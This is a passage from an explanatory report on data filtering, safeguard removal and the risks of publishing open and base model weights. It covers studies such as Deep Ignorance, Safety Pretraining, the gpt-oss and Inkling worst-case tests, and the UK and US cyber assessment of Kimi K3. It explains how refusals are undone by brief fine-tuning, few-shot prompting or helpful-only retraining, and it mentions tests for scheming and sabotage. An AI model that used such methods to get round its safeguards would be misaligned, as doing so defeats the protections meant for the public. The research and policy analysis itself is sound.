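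Researchers have also tried to make the effects of filtering last longer. O'Brien and colleagues added machine-written documents containing false information about hazardous biology, expecting the errors to interfere with later learning. The documents slightly slowed relearning on the multiple-choice test, but they often raised the models' scores before retraining, perhaps because biology-themed text taught the models to exploit clues in the questions. *DETER* (2026) instead uses the excluded text during pretraining to suppress learning of the subject, in the hope of making later fine-tuning harder.

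### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can also get hazardous information from its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of papers about hazardous biology and related subjects. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract with the answer. As intended, they had kept their reading ability and general grasp of biology, which were enough for them to use the text.

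Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this. But once the team had fine-tuned the models on the subject, none of the defences worked when the prompt contained the answer.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can search for the information could read it without the model's help. That is true of a single fact in an abstract, but the argument is weaker when an agent can find dozens of papers, reconcile them and explain them to someone who couldn't have understood them alone. The agents in ABC-Bench may have succeeded in large part because they used online information well, an ability that filtering is meant to preserve.

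Filtering is useful when a model's weights are open, because anyone running the model can remove its safeguards, and filtering at least forces them to find the missing information. It may be unnecessary while the developer controls the model and can stop it from using hazardous text it finds online, since the same safeguard could apply to facts in its weights.

### Filtering facts and filtering behaviour

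Filtering out toxic or harmful text in general has had less encouraging results. It can make a base model less toxic, just as further pretraining on non-toxic web pages did for GPT-2, but difficulties appear later, when developers try to control the model's behaviour.

*Safety Pretraining* compared 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on different selections of web text, which a classifier had scored from 0 (safe) to 5 (seriously harmful). After the same safety tuning, all the models answered almost no harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems to test how well the refusals survived harmless training. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after this fine-tuning.

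| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages scored 0, plus mildly unsafe pages rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues refusing harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Training only on the safest pages made the model comply more often than training on everything. The researchers think this is because a model that has never seen unsafe material doesn't learn how to respond to it. The five-point difference is modest, though, and the safest pages covered fewer facts and subjects, which could have weakened the model in other ways. The benefit of adding rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons is much larger and so more convincing.

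Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, deliberately added toxic text to training data. They trained versions of the one-billion-parameter model Olmo-1B on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The base models became more toxic as 4chan's share of the data rose from 0% to 25%. The researchers then steered the models by shifting their internal activity away from toxicity during text generation. After steering, models trained with a moderate amount of 4chan text were less toxic than the one trained only on clean text, but toxicity rose again when the 4chan share was too high.

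Their explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. A model has more concepts than dimensions in which to represent them, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

*E*<sub>*i*</sub> = max |**v**<sub>*i*</sub> · **v**<sub>*j*</sub>|, over all *j* ≠ *i*

where each **v** is a direction of length 1, so *E* ranges from 0 to 1. In a toy model, a concept that was rare in the training data was highly entangled, and its entanglement fell as the researchers added examples of it. If toxicity is rare in the data, steering a model away from it may therefore disturb unrelated concepts. The evidence from Olmo-1B itself is weaker. Training with 25% 4chan text raised the accuracy of probes for toxicity by only about one percentage point on average, although more parts of the model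 became very good at detecting it.

O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for propensities. If the training data never mentions when the World Health Organization was founded, a model can only guess the year. But it can write an insult or try to comply with a request without having been trained on any particular document, because ordinary text contains the necessary words and patterns. A few examples in a prompt can bring out the behaviour, whereas the prompt has to state a missing fact.

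They tested this idea on two safety-tuned models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on unfiltered text and the other on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. They used several attacks to try to make both models comply with 250 harmful requests. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying, and few-shot prompting worked substantially better on it than on the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking did protect the models, so their small size doesn't explain why filtering failed.

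The result fits the explanation but isn't a controlled test of it. *Deep Ignorance* used models that were four times as large and had no safety tuning, and tested them on multiple-choice questions instead of harmful requests. Any of these differences could have contributed to the contrast.

When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from the training data of protein models, performance fell mainly on those families. Accurate predictions about a family evidently depended largely on data from that family. But the dependence was only partial, since performance improved after fine-tuning on non-viral proteins. The language models from *Deep Ignorance* also stayed well above chance on multiple-choice questions.

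In Rathi and Radford's refusal experiment, removing medical documents made it harder to teach a model when to refuse, much as removing toxic text did in the other studies. Filtering for knowledge can therefore also affect later training in behaviour. Removing individual tokens instead of whole documents avoided this problem.

Practical skills may be the hardest to filter out. Many of WMDP's cybersecurity questions require finding weaknesses in program code, which a model could learn to do from ordinary programming text. Filtering out documents about attacks would remove known techniques, but a model that understands code well might work out new ones. The filtering experiments with language models concentrated on biology, medicine and weapons of mass destruction, so they provide little evidence about such skills.

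## What this means for releasing base weights

Releasing a base model's weights gives people access to whatever the model learned from its training data, with little or no refusal behavior to remove first. The case against release has four premises: the model has hazardous knowledge, prompting alone is enough to elicit it, the answers help an attacker more than existing sources would, and nobody can undo the release.

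### The case against release

Capable open models hold a great deal of hazardous knowledge, at least as WMDP measures it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 score 83% on the biology questions and Gemma 4 scores 79%. After correction for guessing, these scores are between 72% and 78%. Safety tuning has rarely changed such scores by more than three points, so the base and tuned versions of a model should score about the same.

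The best reply is that a developer can train a base model with less hazardous knowledge, as O'Brien and colleagues did by filtering the training data. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* describes another method, for models built from many sub-networks called experts, only some of which process each token. The method moves hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can delete before publishing the rest. Biology scores fell to between 30% and 34%, and scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by four to six points. Low scores alone don't prove that the knowledge would be hard to restore, as the failure of circuit breaking showed.

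Outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer has filtered hazardous material out of a model's training data. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have reported looking into filtering, according to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute. But the public doesn't know their current methods or how well these work. For Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, NVIDIA lists the size and collection of the training data as undisclosed. Without better information, it is safer to assume that a capable base model has hazardous knowledge.

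There is less evidence that prompting alone brings out hazardous knowledge. Wang and colleagues got relevant answers from base Llama-2 models this way, but the answers had little technical detail and no expert checked them. Newer base models know more, but some, such as Qwen3.5 and Apertus 1.5, seldom give harmful answers. Someone who tried harder might get more of them.

But an attacker can train a base model as well as prompt it. In *Refuse without Refusal*, training on about 1,300 examples turned base models into assistants that answered most harmless requests, and anyone can download instruction data that contains hardly any refusals. The premise about prompting therefore matters mainly for people who can run a model but can't train one.

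The least settled point is whether the answers would help an attacker. The human trials of 2026 found a large benefit on written biology questions but little in the laboratory, and no participant used a base model. Researchers usually discuss this question in terms of marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), defines as the extent to which a release adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose.

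For a base model, those existing sources include textbooks, search engines, other base models and tuned models with their safeguards removed. A new base model that is weaker than one already online adds almost nothing by this measure. This is a strong defense of most base releases, but not of one more capable than anything else available to download.

Assessing marginal risk one release at a time can also mislead developers. Bengio and colleagues point out that increases in risk can compound even if each looks acceptable. If each of ten releases raises risk 5% above its previous level, the total rises by 63%.

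Measuring the increase is hard too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) observes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with what is already available. (Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models.) A reassuring result is also weaker evidence than an alarming one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger telling Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

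There is little dispute that a release is permanent. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but they can't delete the copies people have saved. UK AISI adds that a developer can make a dangerous model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement.

A better reply is that withholding a model may only postpone the same situation. Bengio and colleagues put the leading open models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, suggests a shorter gap. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

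A delay of a few months can still be worthwhile. A developer can't withdraw a model once it is published, so waiting makes sense whenever it is likely to bring new evidence or better defences. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 for that reason, although students rebuilt the model before the full version came out.

### If the safeguards come off anyway

The main argument for publishing base weights is compatible with most of these points. It is that developers usually publish a tuned version as well, and that version's safeguards are so easy to remove that the base version adds little risk.

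There is strong evidence that safeguards can be removed with little effort. Six fine-tuning updates undid most of Llama-2's refusals, and Zhao and Dong published helpful-only versions of ten open models. Some training methods are meant to make safeguards resist tampering, but UK AISI says that a few dozen examples can undo the current ones within minutes. A chat model with its safeguards removed is usually more useful to an attacker than a base model, because it already follows instructions.

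The argument can fail for some people, and a simple condition identifies them. For a given person, let *C*<sub>strip</sub> be the cost of getting a tuned model without its safeguards, and *C*<sub>base</sub> the cost of getting equally useful help from the base model. Cost here includes skill and hardware as well as money. If the person can afford *B*, publishing the base version alongside the tuned one makes a difference only when:

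*C*<sub>base</sub> ≤ *B* < *C*<sub>strip</sub>

People who can't retrain a model are the most likely to fall in that range. Tse and colleagues describe four kinds of user: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools and published jailbreaks, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and groups with resources like a model developer's. An ordinary user can't retrain a model but might be able to write a few worked examples.

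But ordinary users rarely need to strip a model themselves. As Tse and colleagues point out, a more skilled group can do it once and upload the result, which reduces *C*<sub>strip</sub> to the effort of downloading it. For a popular model of moderate size, the base version gives ordinary users an advantage only until somebody uploads a stripped one.

Very large models may be different because few people have hardware that can run them, let alone retrain them. Kimi K3's weights, for example, are a 1.56-terabyte download, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Most users have to go through a hosting company, and seven were offering K3 by the day its weights came out. If hosts offered the base version of such a model but no stripped version, ordinary users would gain something they could not have made themselves. Hosts could still choose to monitor users and filter their requests.

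An attacker also needs more than skill at training models. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes, including technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, money and time. The attacker who gains most from base weights has enough skill to prompt the model well and enough knowledge to catch its mistakes, but has no way to fine-tune a model or find one whose safety training has already been removed, which is an unusual combination.

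The argument also depends on safeguards staying easy to remove. Some researchers are trying to develop safeguards that would take nearly as much work to remove as retraining the whole model. If they succeed, *C*<sub>strip</sub> will rise sharply, and publishing the base version would give attackers an easy way around them.

Unlearning has the same problem, because a developer who erases hazardous knowledge after pretraining still releases that knowledge by publishing the original base model. Filtering the training data avoids this.

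If the argument is right, it also counts against publishing the tuned version of a dangerous model. Suppose the risk of some harm is 10 on an arbitrary scale, publishing a tuned model raises it to 30, and also publishing the base version raises it to 31. The base version accounts for only 1 point of the 21-point increase because the tuned model's safeguards are weak, and that weakness also makes the tuned model nearly as dangerous as one with no safeguards.

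A developer who accepts the argument should therefore judge both versions by what the model can do without safeguards. If those capabilities are acceptable, publishing the base version as well does little harm. Otherwise, the developer should keep both sets of weights private and offer access only through its own service, because withholding only the base version achieves little. UK AISI lists keeping high-risk systems closed among its strategies. Zhang notes that American and British government bodies have acknowledged this as one of the strongest safeguards, but that no clear mechanism exists for deciding when to use it.

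### Which releases included a base version

Developers follow no common practice on base weights.

| Model | Developer | Year | Base version published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 2025 | Yes |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | 2025 | No |
| Olmo 3 | Allen Institute for AI | 2025 | Yes |
| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | 2026 | For some sizes |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek | 2026 | Yes, for both Flash and Pro |
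| Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 2026 | None listed by May 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2026 | None listed on the model card |

DeepSeek published the largest base model in the table, V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. V4 Flash has 284 billion. The newsletter Interconnects reports that only some sizes of Qwen3.5 came with base models.

Moonshot AI seems to have moved away from releasing base models. Its *Kimi K2 Base* recommends the base model to researchers and builders who want full control, but its *Kimi K3* mentions only the finished assistant.

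Demand for base versions is small. In May 2026, Moonshot AI's page on Hugging Face showed about 9,900 downloads for K2's base version and 823,000 for the first assistant version. The counts don't show who downloaded them, but base models need worked examples or further training, so they probably appeal mostly to specialists.

Safety testing varies as much as release practice. The K3 model card gives results on more than 40 benchmarks for reasoning, coding, agent work and vision, but none for safety. The Olmo team reported safety scores after each stage of tuning. OpenAI and Thinking Machines, an American AI company, went further and tested what their models could do with the safeguards removed.

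### Worst-case tests of gpt-oss and Inkling

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, this version still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" capability in both subjects under its safety policy. gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available from open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

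The comparison with o3 is evidence that gpt-oss fell below OpenAI's threshold, but it doesn't measure marginal risk very well. People could use o3 only through OpenAI's services, with safeguards, so its abilities were not freely available. The comparison with open models comes closer to measuring what a release adds, and there OpenAI could not rule out a small increase.

OpenAI did not publish a base version, but we can infer something about one from its test. The maliciously tuned model started with much the same knowledge and was then trained to use it, so it should do at least as well as a base model that is only prompted. If this evidence showed that the released weights were safe enough to publish, withholding the base version probably prevented little harm. Withholding it also did not keep base-like weights off the internet for long, since Jack Morris published his retrained version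 within two weeks.

Thinking Machines used a similar test for Inkling and Inkling-Small, two open-weight models it released in 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) describes how the company tested the models itself on weapons-related knowledge, hacking and a broad set of harmful requests. It also gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. FAR.AI tested for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users.

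For the third evaluation, the company fine-tuned helpful-only versions of both models because it did not consider refusals a durable safeguard once weights are public. These versions gave no new help with weapons or hacking tasks and performed about as well as existing open models. Thinking Machines concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond what those models already posed.

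The company did not treat matching existing models as enough, and also asked whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, its accessibility or the ease of customising it would make harmful abilities easier to use. A developer should ask the same about a base version, which may contain no more knowledge than the tuned version but could change who can access that knowledge.

Thinking Machines assessed its own model, and the account gives conclusions but no scores. The company reasons in part that defenders already face models at least as strong as Inkling. Almost any developer releasing a model behind the frontier could make the same argument, and if many do, small increases in risk can accumulate without any one developer seeming responsible. The company accepts that its approach will have to change as its models become more capable.

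### The British and American tests of Kimi K3

Governments have begun testing other countries' open models too. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* came out on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before it published the weights.

The institutes tested only cybersecurity. One benchmark, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at such tasks in June. K3 never managed to run any code the attacker likes on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

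The institutes also had models attack a simulated company network, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got through 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models did so six and seven times. The network had no active defenders and had been deliberately built with a route for the attack. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

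K3 was therefore well behind the best closed models but ahead of the best open one, so it added something to what people could do without a company's safeguards. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that UK AISI had warned the week before that "cyber defenders have a short window to prepare" for access to frontier abilities without such safeguards.

K3 attempted all of these attacks despite its safeguards. For cybersecurity, at least, the tuned version already behaves much like a helpful-only model. A base version would probably do worse on a 32-step attack, so publishing one would add almost nothing to this risk. This may not be true of biology, which the assessment did not cover.

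### What base weights are good for

Some research needs base weights. Hawkins and colleagues, for example, could not measure how tuning had changed the toxicity of Microsoft's Phi because they had no base version of it. Researchers who want to know whether tuning removed knowledge from a model also need the version from before tuning. Developers need base weights to compare their own base models with others. Moonshot compared K2's base version with an older Qwen model because Alibaba had not published the base version of a newer one.

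Most of the claimed benefits of open weights don't require a base model. Bengio and colleagues mention research by groups that can't afford to train a large model, adaptation to minority languages, specialised work such as legal drafting, and keeping sensitive data on one's own computers. A hospital that wants to summarise patients' notes privately would be better off with a tuned model.

The benefits therefore need the same marginal analysis as the risks. If a tuned version is already public, the base version mainly adds a control for experiments and a starting point for people who want to train an assistant without inheriting another company's choices. These benefits are real, but far fewer people gain from them than from open weights in general.

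A developer can provide some of the benefits of releasing base weights without publishing them. Tse and colleagues suggest giving vetted researchers access to models that are too risky to publish. Thinking Machines recommends fine-tuning services, which let customers train a model on their own data while the company keeps the weights and can cut off anyone who misuses them. Neither option fully replaces a download. Vetting may exclude researchers who aren't affiliated with a well-known institution, and other scientists can't repeat an experiment if the developer later withdraws the model.

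Open weights also let new competitors enter the market much more cheaply, because they can start from someone else's weights instead of spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train a leading model. A base version suits companies that want to do all the tuning themselves.

Publishing weights can also help the company that releases them. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after launching K3 because it had run out of computing power. With the weights public, other companies could serve some of that demand. Moonshot can still earn some of the income because, according to Willison, K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to reach a separate agreement with it.

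### Developers and governments

The public argument is mostly about open weights in general, and commercial interests influence it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called a dystopia. A critic quoted in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) replied, in effect, that American chief executives would hardly lobby against open weights unless they feared the competition. Both may be right about the economics, but their remarks are not relevant to whether a particular model is safe to publish.

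Thinking Machines takes a middle position. It wants developers to choose the most open option that the evidence supports, giving access to defenders first and then widening it in stages, which may stop short of publishing the weights.

Z.AI followed a similar order with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Citing dual-use risks, it first gave the model to vetted security partners for testing, then opened its online service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from the framework that Z.AI helped write.

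The British and American governments have so far relied more on testing and advice than on bans. UK AISI calls open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research" but considers filtering training data and auditing with full access to the weights two of the most important protections. The assessment of K3 contained results but no recommendation for or against the release. In China, according to Tse and colleagues, the national committee on cybersecurity standards has asked developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, specify prohibited uses and warn users of the risks.

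### Whether developers must test the base version

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues say that developers should evaluate the risks of open-weight models before releasing them, though the report sets no rules. They want developers to run the tests used for closed models plus additional ones, because attackers can fine-tune a model to remove its protections. They don't treat base versions separately when discussing open weights.

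The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, though its signatories include Amazon, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. According to Tse and colleagues' summary, its duties extend to openly licensed models that pose "systemic risk". Developers of these models must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity protections. The summary lists no separate duty for base versions, so it is unclear from the summary whether tests of a tuned model would also cover a base version published beside it.

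The code also gives a developer's duties to anyone who modifies a model enough to significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Someone who turned a published base model into a capable helpful-only assistant might have these duties, but a person doing this for harmful purposes is unlikely to file an incident report.

Tse and colleagues' own framework, from November 2026, has the most detailed advice on testing. Under it, developers simulate fine-tuning, weight editing and other tampering, and judge a model by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could make from it. An open model should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one. Developers then place the model in one of three zones: full release, restricted or staged release, or no release.

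To qualify for full release under the framework, a model must pose acceptable risk both as a "base model" and after possible modifications. Here "base model" means the model as its developer releases it, so the framework does not require a separate test of a checkpoint from before tuning.

Testing a tuned model without its safeguards should usually be enough to cover the base version, for the same reason that OpenAI's test of gpt-oss was informative about a base model. The exception is when a developer has used unlearning or another method after pretraining to reduce what the model knows. The base version then has knowledge that the tuned version may lack, so a good result for the tuned version could be misleading. The framework partly covers this case because it calls for developers to repeat the relevant tests after a material change in training methods or in how they release a model. Publishing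 a base version some months after the tuned one would arguably be such a change.
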